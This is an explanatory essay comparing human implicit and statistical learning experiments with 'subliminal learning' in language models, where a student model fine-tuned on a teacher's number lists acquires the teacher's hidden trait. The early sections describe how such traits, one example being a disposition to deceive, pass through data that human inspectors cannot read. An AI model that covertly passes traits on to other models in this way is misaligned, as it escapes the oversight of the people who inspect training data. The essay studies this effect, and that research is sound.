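# Human implicit statistical learning and what it suggests about unintended trait absorption in neural networks

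## What is being compared, and what counts as learning without explicit cues?

Implicit statistical learning is the human ability to pick up regularities from experience without trying, and often without being able to say afterwards what they were. Experiments on it date back to the 1960s. Since 2025, researchers have described an effect that looks similar in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In this effect, a network can acquire a preference or disposition from training data that never mentions it. The two fields share several terms but don't always use them to mean the same things.

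In an example of human learning, a person watches a long stream of pictures and words for an unrelated purpose, and afterwards prefers a cartoon figure that kept appearing next to pleasant words. In an example from neural networks, a language model is trained further on lists of numbers generated by a copy of itself that had been instructed to love owls, and afterwards it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. Neither the person nor the model was told what to learn from the material. However, the pleasant words were visible to the person, whereas the numbers contained no reference to owls.

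A trait is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as a liking for owls, a writing style or a disposition to deceive. Trait absorption means acquiring a trait from exposure or training that was not meant to teach it.

### The terms from psychology

In *Implicit learning*, Cleeremans, Destrebecqz and Boyer (1998) define the term as acquiring information without intending to, and in such a way that the resulting knowledge is hard to express. But people can learn something unintentionally and still be able to describe it. For example, someone who memorises strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules generated them might still be able to report which pairs of letters kept turning up. Cleeremans and colleagues mention a review that lists eleven definitions of implicit learning. Definitions vary partly because "implicit" can describe how people acquire knowledge, the knowledge itself, or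 how they later retrieve it.

Statistical learning is picking up how often things occur, and occur together, from exposure alone. The quantity that researchers most often manipulate is the transitional probability, the chance that one item follows another:

P(B after A) = (number of times B follows A) / (number of times A occurs)

If a syllable occurs 60 times in a recording and another syllable follows it 40 times, the transitional probability is about 0.67. These probabilities tend to be higher within words than across word boundaries, so a listener who is sensitive to them can use them to find words in continuous speech.

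The two traditions overlap but are not identical. *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning* (Monaghan, Schoetensack and Rebuschat, 2019) points out that implicit learning research has generally dealt with structures people cannot consciously inspect, such as grammar, while statistical learning research has often dealt with vocabulary, which they can. *Visual statistical learning in children and young adults* nonetheless reports that most authors tacitly assume statistical learning happens outside awareness. The term "implicit statistical learning" includes that assumption, and *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* uses it to mean extracting information without awareness or any intention to learn.

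Evaluative conditioning is a change in liking for something after it has appeared together with something pleasant or unpleasant. The cartoon figure is an example. The term describes the effect without specifying its cause. The person may have formed an automatic association, or may have noticed the pairing and drawn a conclusion from it. Contingency awareness, which is knowing which things appeared together, is therefore important for telling these explanations apart.

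Priming is the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. In the standard example, from *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, people who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word. They have learned nothing about doctors or nurses, because the association already existed and reading "doctor" briefly activated it.

Experiments need careful design to distinguish such a momentary effect from lasting learning. Suppose an arrow flashes on a screen, too briefly to see, just before a target appears on the left or right. If the arrow points to the correct side on half the trials, it doesn't predict where the target will appear, so any effect on people's speed reflects a habit they already had. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, therefore made the arrow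 point to the target on 75% of trials in one block and 25% in another. Someone who was learning from the arrows would come to respond to them differently in the two blocks.

Duration alone does not reliably distinguish priming from implicit learning. *Short-term auditory priming in freely-moving mice* notes that some priming is prolonged and relies on long-term memory. Cleeremans and colleagues even treat implicit learning as a complex form of priming in a nervous system that never stops learning. If they are right, priming and implicit learning in people differ only in degree.

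### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The small open models common in this research have roughly two to eight billion.

Training starts from a piece of existing text. The model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the prediction error, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, so a better prediction means a smaller loss. The training program then works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts all of them a small distance in the direction that reduces it. This is a gradient step:

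new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

Repeating these steps over an enormous body of text produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller dataset, usually pairs of prompts and responses. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes fine-tuning as adjusting the parameters to raise the sum of log Pr(response | prompt) over all the examples.

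That sum has no term for why somebody put the examples together. Any change that makes the recorded responses more probable counts as an improvement, whether or not the developer intended it. "Unintended" therefore means different things in the two fields. In implicit learning, it means that the learner does not intend to learn. A gradient step requires no such intention from the network, and in trait absorption the word refers to the developer, who wanted to teach something else or nothing in particular.

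Many of the experiments use a cheaper kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the update to one matrix of parameters as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the frozen original, α is a scaling factor that the user chooses, and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the rank. The rank sets the size of the addition. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

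In distillation, a student model trains on responses generated by a teacher model, or uses the teacher's full set of probabilities as targets. Engineers mostly use this to pass skills from a large model to a small one. In the owl experiment and its many variants, the teacher typically gets its trait from a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on the rest without ever giving it the teacher's instruction. Subliminal learning occurs if the student still acquires the teacher's trait from these outputs, which have no meaningful relation to the trait.

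There is a second way to change what a model does, which is to change its input. In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt, with the parameters unchanged, whereas in-weights learning is stored in the parameters by training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, put prompting and fine-tuning into one formula. For a query x and a recorded response y, the loss is the average of

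−log p(y | x, s; θ)

where s is the system prompt and θ stands for the parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning holds s fixed and adjusts θ. One can equally hold θ fixed and search for the s that makes the recorded responses most probable. The owl procedure connects the two routes, since the trait begins as a line of text in the teacher's prompt and ends up in the student's parameters.

In-context learning corresponds only loosely to priming, and in-weights learning only loosely to lasting human learning. A prime usually fades within a short time, while a prompt stays in the input until somebody removes it. The line between the two kinds of learning is also exact in a model, because its parameters are normally frozen during use, but people have no equivalent of that frozen state.

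### Four ways for a cue to be missing

"Without explicit cues" covers at least four situations, and each research tradition has concentrated on some of them.

| Why there is no explicit cue | Example | Where researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is below the threshold of perception | A word flashes up and a pattern covers it at once | Subliminal priming |
| The signal is visible but unattended | Shapes go by while a person is busy with another task | Research on attention; some statistical learning experiments |
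| The person attends to the material, but the regularity goes unnoticed | Someone memorises letter strings that follow hidden rules | Implicit learning; most statistical learning; evaluative conditioning without contingency awareness |
| The material has no meaningful relation to what the learner acquires | A model trains on numbers and comes to favour owls | Subliminal learning in networks |

Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, distinguish signals that are too weak from signals that nobody attends to, which people often confuse. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to trigger the self-sustaining activity across distant brain areas that, on their theory, conscious report requires, even when the person attends to it. A "preconscious" stimulus is strong enough but unattended, and it could become conscious at any moment if attention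 turned to it. People whose attention is elsewhere can miss even a stimulus that stays at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds.

To keep a stimulus below the threshold, experimenters mostly use backward masking. They show the target for about 7 to 50 milliseconds, then cover it with a meaningless pattern for 100 milliseconds or more. Many simply use 17 milliseconds, the shortest exposure a standard monitor allows. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking "The Unconscious" Paradigm, Act I*, object to this habit. They define subliminal perception as responding to a stimulus when perception of it is zero. On their criterion, the experimenter has to adjust the exposure to each individual and demonstrate that perception is zero.

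Implicit learning experiments don't require any of this, because their stimuli are normally plainly visible, though people may not notice how the items relate to one another. Travers and colleagues distinguish "unconscious learning", which is learning from information a person is unaware of, from implicit learning, which is learning without being aware of what one has learned.

Social psychologists have extended the idea to cases where people see the stimulus but are unaware of its influence on them. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, thinks this is a mistake. People may deny an influence because they feel social pressure to deny it, or because it was a minor factor among many, and even a fully self-aware agent could not list everything that affected a choice. *Definitely maybe*, a commentary, defends the wider usage. It argues that the processing of unseen stimuli is perhaps a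 small part of what minds do without awareness, and that studying only that part would be like studying memory only through memorised lists. That seems a fair point about what is worth studying, but it doesn't answer Stafford's complaint about evidence. A participant's denial in an interview is much weaker evidence of unawareness than chance performance on a forced-choice test.

The last row of the table has no close human counterpart, because a list of numbers neither depicts an owl nor expresses a liking for one. Evaluative conditioning may pair a figure with a word arbitrarily, but the word itself is pleasant. In implicit learning experiments, people learn the structure of the letter strings they see, even though the strings mean nothing.

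Researchers disagree about how strictly to interpret "no meaningful relation." *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which a trait could affect a teacher's numbers. The first is semantic. A cat-loving model might produce more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and an alert reader could in principle find that faint link. The second route is through accidental connections among the parameters, left over from their random starting values or from many concepts sharing the same space. In that case, the numbers would contain nothing for a reader to understand. Only the second route fully fits the definition of subliminal learning.

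### The word "subliminal"

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the term "subliminal learning" for neural networks in 2025. Within days, *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the term somewhat misleading, because in human psychology "subliminal" refers to stimuli that people could normally interpret but that fall below the threshold of conscious perception. Psychologists had already been using "subliminal learning" in this literal sense for years. In *Is subliminal learning really passive?*, Seitz and Watanabe (2003) had people identify letters while dots drifted in the background, with too few dots moving together for viewers to tell the direction. They asked whether passive exposure alone produces learning from motion that people cannot see.

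The objection is correct but incomplete. The numbers in a student's training data are not faint or brief, and the student model processes every one of them. But a person reading through the file cannot see the trait. Hu and colleagues describe such traits as "not legibly encoded" in the dataset, so the threshold depends on what a human inspector can detect rather than on what the learner can.

The alternative terms also have problems. "Non-semantic distillation", from the title of Hadley and Gultepe's paper, avoids borrowing from psychology but assumes one account of the mechanism. "Subliminal effects", the term in the notes by Shetty and colleagues, is broader. It covers any case where data that appears to teach one behaviour causes large, unexpected changes in a separate domain, even if the examples are recognisably related to the change. Since the original name has stuck, it is safest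 to treat it as a name rather than a description. Experiments with masked words and invisible arrows may be informative about networks, but the shared adjective "subliminal" is no reason to think they are.

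## What do people learn from patterns nobody pointed out?

Much of the evidence on implicit and statistical learning comes from four procedures, which use letter strings, speech sounds, positions on a screen and cluttered search displays.

### The standard experiments

Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning", introduced the artificial grammar learning task in 1967. It uses letter strings generated from a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows. Each string records the letters along a path that follows the arrows from the entrance to an exit. In the diagram that later researchers have used most, MTTV and VXVRXVT are possible strings, but MXVT is not, because no path puts an X straight after an M. Participants study a set of strings as a memory exercise. Researchers tell them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, then ask them to sort new strings into grammatical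 and ungrammatical ones.

Reber's participants sorted 69% of new strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could not adequately describe how they did it. In *Application of implicit knowledge*, Dienes, Kurz and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 127 psychology students in Salzburg. Students who saw the 20 training strings once scored 62%, and those who saw them twice scored 66%. A third group saw no training strings and scored 54%.

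That third group matters because an untrained person does not always score 50%. In the Salzburg test, 34 of the 63 items were ungrammatical, so a student who rejected everything would also have scored 54%. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found only five studies with untrained control groups, and the controls scored above chance in two of them, at 56% and 57%. One suggested reason is that some grammatical strings, such as MTV, were already familiar to American students. People may also learn during the test itself, since usually half the strings are grammatical. Subtracting the untrained score does not fully correct for this, because incidental features of the strings bias untrained people's answers but not trained people's, according to *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*.

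Infants can't sort letter strings, but they listen longer to some sounds than to others. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech without pauses or changes of stress. The speech consisted of four invented words, *bidaku*, *padoti*, *golabu* and *tupiro*, each spoken 45 times in random order, with no word spoken twice in a row. The only clue to where a word began was the transitional probability P(Y|X), the chance that syllable Y comes right after syllable X.

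The syllable *bi* occurs 45 times and *da* follows it every time, so P(da|bi) = 45/45 = 1.0. The syllable *ku* ends a word, so any of the three other words can follow it. *Pa* follows *ku* about 15 times out of 45, so P(pa|ku) = 1/3.

The researchers then played single three-syllable strings, each for as long as the infant kept looking towards the loudspeaker. Infants listened to words from the stream for 7.97 seconds on average and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Longer listening to the new strings suggests that the infants recognised the words. Another 24 infants faced a harder comparison, between words and "part-words", which join the end of one word to the start of the next. They had heard the part-words in the stream too, but still listened to them for longer than to the words, 7.60 seconds against 6.77.

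Infants could have produced this second result just by tracking how often each string occurred, since a word occurs 45 times in such a stream and a part-word only about 15 times. To rule this out, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, matched words and part-words for frequency while keeping their transitional probabilities different, and infants still told them apart.

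Whether transitional probability is exactly what people track is less certain. Perruchet (2008), in a review chapter called *Implicit Learning*, points out that several measures of association rise and fall together and that few studies have separated them. One alternative, ΔP, subtracts the chance that Y turns up after anything other than X:

ΔP = P(Y|X) − P(Y|not X)

ΔP is still 1.0 for *bi* and *da*, but it is about 0.27 for *ku* and *pa* because *pa* also follows other syllables. Even rats and pigeons are sensitive to ΔP. In one comparison of several measures, the one that best fitted people's responses also took into account how well the second item predicted the first.

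Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced the serial reaction time task in 1987. An asterisk appears at one of four places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching button as fast as possible. For some participants, the asterisk repeated a fixed sequence of ten positions over eight blocks of 100 trials, while for others it moved at random. People who get the sequence become faster than people who get random positions, and, as Cleeremans and colleagues note, they often cannot describe the pattern. Perruchet reports that people readily learn to predict the next position from the last two, but less clearly from the last three. One experiment found no effect of the position four steps back even after 60,000 practice trials.

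In contextual cueing, the regularity is a spatial layout. In the original version of the task, according to Chen and Hutchinson (2023) in *When memory meets distraction*, participants search for a letter T among scattered Ls. Chun and Jiang (1998), in *Contextual cueing*, ran six experiments with 108 people in all. Half of the layouts repeated throughout the session, with the target in the same place each time, and people found the target faster in those layouts than in new ones. Wang (2019), in a doctoral thesis, found a benefit even when a single layout was paired with up to four target positions.

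Researchers have since extended this work beyond letters and syllables. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations across the senses and in other species, all without instruction, reward or feedback. But people do not learn every regularity they encounter. Several experiments found no learning of a repeated segment when participants followed a target that moved smoothly instead of jumping between fixed places. Expectations can also interfere with learning. In an experiment that Perruchet describes, city names replaced the letters of an artificial grammar, and participants read each string as a travelling salesman's route. They learned the grammar when the routes linked nearby cities, as one would expect of a salesman, but showed no learning when the routes did not.

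### Rules, fragments or stored examples

Reber thought that his participants had unconsciously worked out the rules of the grammar. Two rival accounts don't involve rules. In the first, people remember whole training strings and accept a new string if it resembles one of them. In the second, they learn fragments, mostly pairs and triples of letters, and reject strings with unfamiliar fragments. All three accounts predict above-chance sorting, because a rule that forbids X after M also keeps the pair MX out of the training strings.

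Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested the fragment account by showing one group of participants only the letter pairs that made up the training strings. This group sorted new strings as well as people who had studied whole strings, even though nobody could derive the full grammar from a list of pairs. Other experiments showed that people also learn a little more than pairs, such as which letters can begin or end a string and where in a string a given pair can occur.

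The evidence for stored examples has been less consistent. In one experiment, people were more willing to accept test strings that differed by a single letter from a training string, whether or not they were grammatical. But strings that resemble each other also share fragments. When Knowlton and Squire matched the test strings for common pairs and triples of letters in 1994, the effect of resemblance disappeared. Perruchet cites later work supporting a role for stored examples and concludes that they probably have some influence but can't explain everything.

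Reber and Lewis had a cleverer argument that people learn rules. Any set of training strings is a sample from the grammar, so some letter pairs will be more common in the sample than in the grammar as a whole. They reported that people's knowledge matched the whole grammar better than the sample, which suggested that people had learned the grammar itself. In *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, Perruchet and colleagues (1992) trained people on letter pairs alone and found the same pattern. Since those people could not have abstracted the grammar, the pattern must have come from biases in the original procedure.

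Other supposed demonstrations of rule learning turned out to depend on by-products of the rules. McGeorge and Burton had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers that each contained a single 3. Participants then saw pairs of numbers and had to say which one they had seen before. Both were new, but people tended to choose the one with a 3, and could report nothing relevant about that digit. Some of this apparent unconscious knowledge of a rule came from avoiding numbers with repeated digits, which Wright and Burton noticed are rarer when one digit is fixed. If the other places are filled at random from the nine remaining digits, about 31% of numbers with one 3 contain a repeat, against 54% of numbers with no 3.

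A similar thing happened with a reaction-time task in which a target moved among four quadrants. The experimenters divided the trials into hidden groups of five, two random positions followed by three set by rules. People became faster on the rule-governed trials, and the experimenters credited them with a powerful unconscious ability to discover rules. But the rules never sent the target straight back to the quadrant it had just left, so such moves were rare and occurred only on the random trials. A person who reacted slowly to rare moves would produce the same result without noticing the groups of five.

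These reanalyses bear on trait absorption more directly than the original experiments do, because the experimenters built one regularity into the material and people picked up another that came along with it. Anyone checking what people might learn from the four-digit numbers would have looked for the 3 and could easily have missed the shortage of repeats. Yet the repeats could be counted, as could letter pairs and back-and-forth moves.

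The main remaining evidence that people learn rules comes from transfer experiments, which train people on one set of letters and test them on another, for example by replacing every M with a C and every X with a P. People can't then rely on familiar fragments, but they still score above 50%. Reber wrote in 1993 that only abstract knowledge could explain this.

Redington and Chater doubted it for two reasons. First, typical transfer scores are between 55% and 60%, about where some untrained groups score, although the better-controlled studies persuaded them that transfer is probably real. Second, they showed that transfer can occur without rules. A model that stored only letter pairs and triples, and did all its abstracting during the test, outperformed human participants. In the standard materials, a person could score 58% just by noticing that the first two letters of a grammatical string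 always differ. Four of the 25 ungrammatical test strings break that pattern, so rejecting those four and accepting everything else gets 29 out of 50 right.

Some transfer seems to depend on deliberate reasoning. Transfer is better when people are told to search for rules as they study the strings, and in one experiment only those with enough explicit knowledge of the rules showed it. Transfer also typically fails in the serial reaction time task, where nobody asks participants to apply what they have learned. But deliberate reasoning can hardly explain transfer in infants. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds sequences such as *gatiti* and *linana*, then tested them with new syllables. The infants listened longer to *wofewo*, which breaks the pattern, than to *wofefe*, which keeps it.

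Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules, but an infant who notices only whether each syllable repeats the one before would also hear both *gatiti* and *wofefe* as "different, then same". Perruchet argues that adult transfer requires only this sensitivity to repetition. It is a form of abstraction, since it carries over to new sounds or letters, but it is much less than knowing a grammar. Similarly, in *Implicit learning of a recursive rule in an artificial grammar*, participants coped with strings that had copies of a pattern nested inside one another, but they seemed to do it by recognising chunks, and they did not spontaneously extend the rule indefinitely.

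Knowlton and Squire (1996) argued that people learn abstract rules as well as particular fragments, because they found learning even on tests where the simplest statistical cues were uninformative. Critics usually reply that a subtler statistic might have remained, but this is hard to rule out, which makes the reply a little too convenient. Pothos (2007), in *Theories of artificial grammar learning*, found no satisfactory consensus after decades of work. Still, Perruchet reports that direct tests between the rule-based and statistical accounts have favoured the statistical one, and nobody disputes that people learn statistical patterns.

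### Motion too faint to see

In all of these experiments, people could perceive the stimuli. *Perceptual learning without perception* (Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki, 2001) reports the closest human case of lasting learning from a subliminal signal. As in Seitz and Watanabe's later experiment, participants identified letters while dots drifted in the background in a direction too faint to make out. After many repetitions of this task, the researchers tested them with motion strong enough to see. Participants had become better at judging the direction they had been exposed to, but not other directions.

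Watanabe and colleagues took this to mean that a feature sensitises the visual system merely by appearing often. Seitz and Watanabe's 2003 follow-up cast doubt on that explanation. They showed several faint directions of motion equally often, but only one coincided with the letters that people were trying to identify. Performance improved only for that direction. *Is Task-Irrelevant Learning Really Task-Irrelevant?* describes the leading theory, which is that success on the letter task releases a diffuse learning signal in the brain that strengthens whatever else is present at the time, including motion that the person can't see. This dependence on timing may help explain why exposure so often teaches people nothing. Huang (2007) describes earlier findings that people failed to learn from task-irrelevant information even though it was plainly visible.

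The effect has held up fairly well since then. Nishina, Seitz and colleagues (2007) tested whether it was limited to motion by using faint, stationary striped patches hidden in visual noise. Bruns and Watanabe (2019), in *Perceptual learning of task-irrelevant features depends on the sensory context*, again paired one invisible direction of motion with the targets and showed two others only with the other characters. People learned the paired direction better when the other two were close to it, so the amount of learning also depends on the surrounding signals. Wang, Tamaki and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perceptual learning of a primitive feature in human V1/V2*, linked this kind of learning to the earliest visual areas of the cortex.

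Watanabe is an author of all three of these later studies, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. In the 2020 study *Perceptually unidentifiable stimuli influence cortical processing and behavioral performance*, researchers showed monkeys natural images below the threshold of perception while recording from cells in the primary visual cortex. The monkeys then judged whether two visible presentations of an image differed in orientation, by as little as 3 degrees. They did better with images they had already been shown than with new ones. The researchers swapped the two sets of images between monkeys, so the advantage can't have come from one set being easier.

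So a signal that nobody can see can leave a lasting change in perception. But the change is narrow, because participants became better at seeing the specific motion shown on the screen. Nothing in these experiments resembles a new preference or a change in character.

### How large, lasting and stable the effects are

Effect sizes vary considerably between procedures. In the Salzburg experiment, where scores within each group had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, one exposure to the strings raised performance by 1.0 standard deviations over the untrained group, and two exposures raised it by 1.5. Both effects are large by the usual conventions, but they are approximate because of the problems with untrained controls. The infants' extra listening time of less than a second is an effect size of about 0.4 in both experiments. Each of those experiments had only 24 infants, so the true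 effect could easily be somewhat larger or smaller. Johnson (2020), reviewing more than twenty years of research on infants, concludes that much about the underlying mechanisms remains unknown.

Researchers have mostly tested people within minutes of the exposure, so there is less evidence about how long the learning lasts. Some of the better evidence comes from contextual cueing. Chun and Jiang's later paper, *Implicit, long-term spatial contextual memory*, found that memory for the layouts lasted at least a week and that telling people to memorise the layouts did not improve their learning.

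A task can produce a reliable average effect and still be a poor measure of any one person. Priya Kalra and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving young adults four implicit learning tasks, then new versions of them a week later. Young (2019), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports 64 participants, while the University of Toronto, where one of the researchers works, reports 68. On three of the tasks, including one with a predictable sequence of positions, people's first and second scores were moderately related. Scores were unrelated to IQ or working memory.

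Artificial grammar learning was the exception. The researchers suspected that people had begun to search for rules by the second session, which is plausible because they learn at the first test that rules exist. Chance may also be part of the reason. The score of a student with a true success rate of 62% would vary by about 6 percentage points from one 63-item test to another by chance alone, and the total spread between students in Salzburg was only 8 points.

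## Is that learning unconscious?

Reber believed his participants had learned the grammar unconsciously, because they could use it but not describe it. Later researchers have mostly relied on a stricter version of that argument. If people improve at a task but then score no better than chance on a test of awareness, the researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious.

In contextual cueing, for example, nobody disputes that people search repeated layouts faster than new ones. To test whether they are aware of the repetition, the experimenter mixes repeated and new layouts at the end of the session and asks which look familiar. If people say "seen before" about as often for the new layouts as for the repeated ones, researchers usually conclude that they learned the layouts without awareness. But a score near chance can have several other causes.

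### What an awareness test has to measure

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for testing whether learning is unconscious. Under the information criterion, the experimenter must ask about the knowledge that improved performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

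They argue that a well-known 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues met neither condition. Participants followed a target around the four quadrants of a screen in runs of seven trials. Its position on the seventh trial depended on its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. Over 4,608 runs, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered. But the target's position on the sixth trial was enough to show that two of the quadrants were twice as likely as the other two to come next. Someone who noticed this could respond faster and still be counted as unaware, since the experimenters asked only for complete sequences of positions.

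Researchers made a similar mistake with artificial grammars. In 1978, Reber and a colleague observed that much of what their participants could describe was which letter pairs were allowed and which were forbidden. Knowledge of letter pairs alone can explain how well people sort the strings, so the participants had described at least part of what they had learned. Perruchet points out that the researchers instead concluded that participants had learned rules unconsciously.

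Sensitivity is harder to guarantee. People often recognise things they can't recall, so asking them to describe a pattern misses knowledge that a recognition test would find. Recognition tests can miss knowledge too. One team found chance-level recognition after a serial reaction time task, but another found very high recognition when it repeated the procedure and paid participants for each correct answer. The first team's participants had perhaps not tried very hard at a tedious test. Forgetting can also lower scores when the test comes late, but asking people during the learning phase draws their attention to the pattern they are not supposed to notice. Both criteria apply equally to tests of whether a language model can describe what it picked up in training.

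### Small samples and false reports of unawareness

A score near chance is also weak evidence of unawareness if only a few people took the test. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 statistical analyses of awareness from 73 studies of contextual cueing. Scores did not differ significantly from chance in 78.5% of the analyses, but they did in the other 21.5%, and only about 5% should have been significant if everyone had been guessing. About two-thirds of the results were above chance, when guessing would put no more than half of them there. Across the 96 analyses for which Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size, the pooled awareness effect was 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37).

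The median sample was 16 people, which is too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. Suppose that the true awareness effect is 0.3 standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, is then

1/√16 = 0.25 standard deviations

With 16 people, a conventional two-sided test requires an average about 2.13 standard errors above chance:

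2.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

The effect measured in the sample therefore has to exceed the true effect by 0.23, nearly one standard error, before the result is significant. That happens in about one study in five. In the other four, researchers would wrongly report that participants were unaware. The published studies show a similar pattern. To detect an effect of 0.31 four times out of five, a study would need 84 participants.

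Journals' preference for significant results does not seem to be the main reason for the positive findings of awareness. If it were, those findings should have come mainly from short, noisy tests, but longer tests were more likely to detect awareness. In one experiment, recognition was indistinguishable from chance after 24 test trials and above chance after 96. When Vadillo and colleagues removed every significant result, the rest still averaged 0.16 standard deviations above chance.

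The pooled figure may still be somewhat too high, because researchers who found no awareness often didn't report the numbers needed to include their results in the review. A separate analysis showed that most individual results slightly favoured no awareness and none strongly did, while some strongly favoured awareness. So the review shows that participants knew something as a group, but not that every participant did.

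Such faint recognition can accompany a large improvement in search speed partly because the speed measure usually draws on more than 500 trials, and the recognition test on a few dozen at most. Another reason is that people seem to learn only a few of the layouts. Suppose someone consciously knows two of the 12 repeated layouts and guesses about the rest. On average, this person will say "seen before" to seven of the repeated layouts (the two known ones and half of the other ten) and to six of 12 new ones. Even with perfect knowledge of two layouts, they therefore say "seen before" to only 58% of the repeated layouts, compared with 50% of the new ones.

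Research on probabilistic cueing, in which a target appears more often in one part of the display than elsewhere, has the same problem as research on contextual cueing. *Unconscious or underpowered* reports that earlier experiments, taken together, showed signs of awareness that the individual studies were too small to detect. Two new studies with more sensitive tests both found awareness.

### Selecting the people who seem unaware

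Some researchers try to avoid these problems by keeping only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If those people still search repeated layouts faster, their learning seems to have been unconscious.

Vadillo and colleagues showed why this doesn't follow by simulating 1,000 participants. Each had a single amount of knowledge, s, which determined both scores, apart from separate random errors e₁ and e₂:

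search advantage in milliseconds = 100s + 30e₁

awareness score = 0.3s + e₂

In the simulation, participants' knowledge had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors averaged zero. The whole group had a search advantage of about 100 milliseconds. Participants with awareness scores of zero or less still had an advantage of about 70 milliseconds, although the simulation contained no separate store of unconscious knowledge.

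This is regression to the mean. An awareness score from a short test depends more on luck than on knowledge, so choosing people with low scores mostly selects people who guessed badly. Their bad luck doesn't carry over to the search task, so their average there moves back towards the whole group's. Selecting individual layouts that people failed to recognise causes the same problem.

### Comparing search times with explicit answers

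A search advantage in milliseconds and a recognition score in percentage points are also hard to compare. Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. The average weights of girls and boys differ by about 100 grams, while individual weights have a standard deviation of about 400 grams. Someone who weighs many hundreds of babies will find a clear difference between the averages, but will be right only about 55% of the time when guessing each baby's sex from its weight. By the usual reasoning, this combination would suggest unconscious knowledge of the babies' sex, even though the guesser used all the information in the weights.

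Meyen and colleagues therefore require researchers to demonstrate an "indirect task advantage". People's search times, the indirect measure, must distinguish repeated layouts from new ones better than their explicit answers do. To put both on one scale, they use a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of repeated layouts that a person calls repeated, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of new layouts they call repeated. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Pure guessing makes the two rates equal, which gives a d′ of zero. For search times, Meyen and colleagues treat every search faster than the person's median as an answer of "repeated" and every slower one as "new". Where they lacked the individual trials, they estimated this sensitivity from published statistics.

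By the end of one of Chun and Jiang's original experiments, 14 people found targets 50 milliseconds faster in repeated layouts than in new ones. The d′ was 0.11 for their recognition answers and an estimated 0.24 for their search times. We would expect a difference in this direction if the learning were unconscious, but its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.55, so the experiment can't settle the question.

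Meyen and colleagues analysed 20 studies, with 56 experiments and conditions, and found no reliable advantage for search times in 19 of the studies. The other study showed an advantage in four conditions, but people in those conditions were already faster on the "repeated" layouts in the first block, before any layout had repeated, so those layouts were probably just easier. The researchers deliberately made several choices that favoured finding an advantage. Still, in a Bayesian version of the analysis, the evidence was against an advantage in only 28 of the 56 cases and inconclusive in 24.

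Defenders of unconscious learning also point out that people who do better on the awareness test don't reliably show a larger search advantage. Colagiuri and Livesey tested 766 people and found a correlation of only 0.03. With so many participants, a small sample can't be the explanation. Measurement noise may be part of it, since the correlation that researchers observe is approximately

true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

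Reliability means how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. If both reliabilities were 0.4, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of only 0.4. That is still far above 0.03, so noise alone could explain the result only if the measures were much less reliable. Meyen and colleagues suggest that an average over the whole session also mixes up how much people learned with how quickly they learned it. Recognising a layout might also slow a person's search, which would weaken the correlation further. These causes are possible but have not been demonstrated. Their more direct answer is that only 48 of the 766 people, or 6.3%, had a significant indirect task advantage, when about 5% would be expected by chance.

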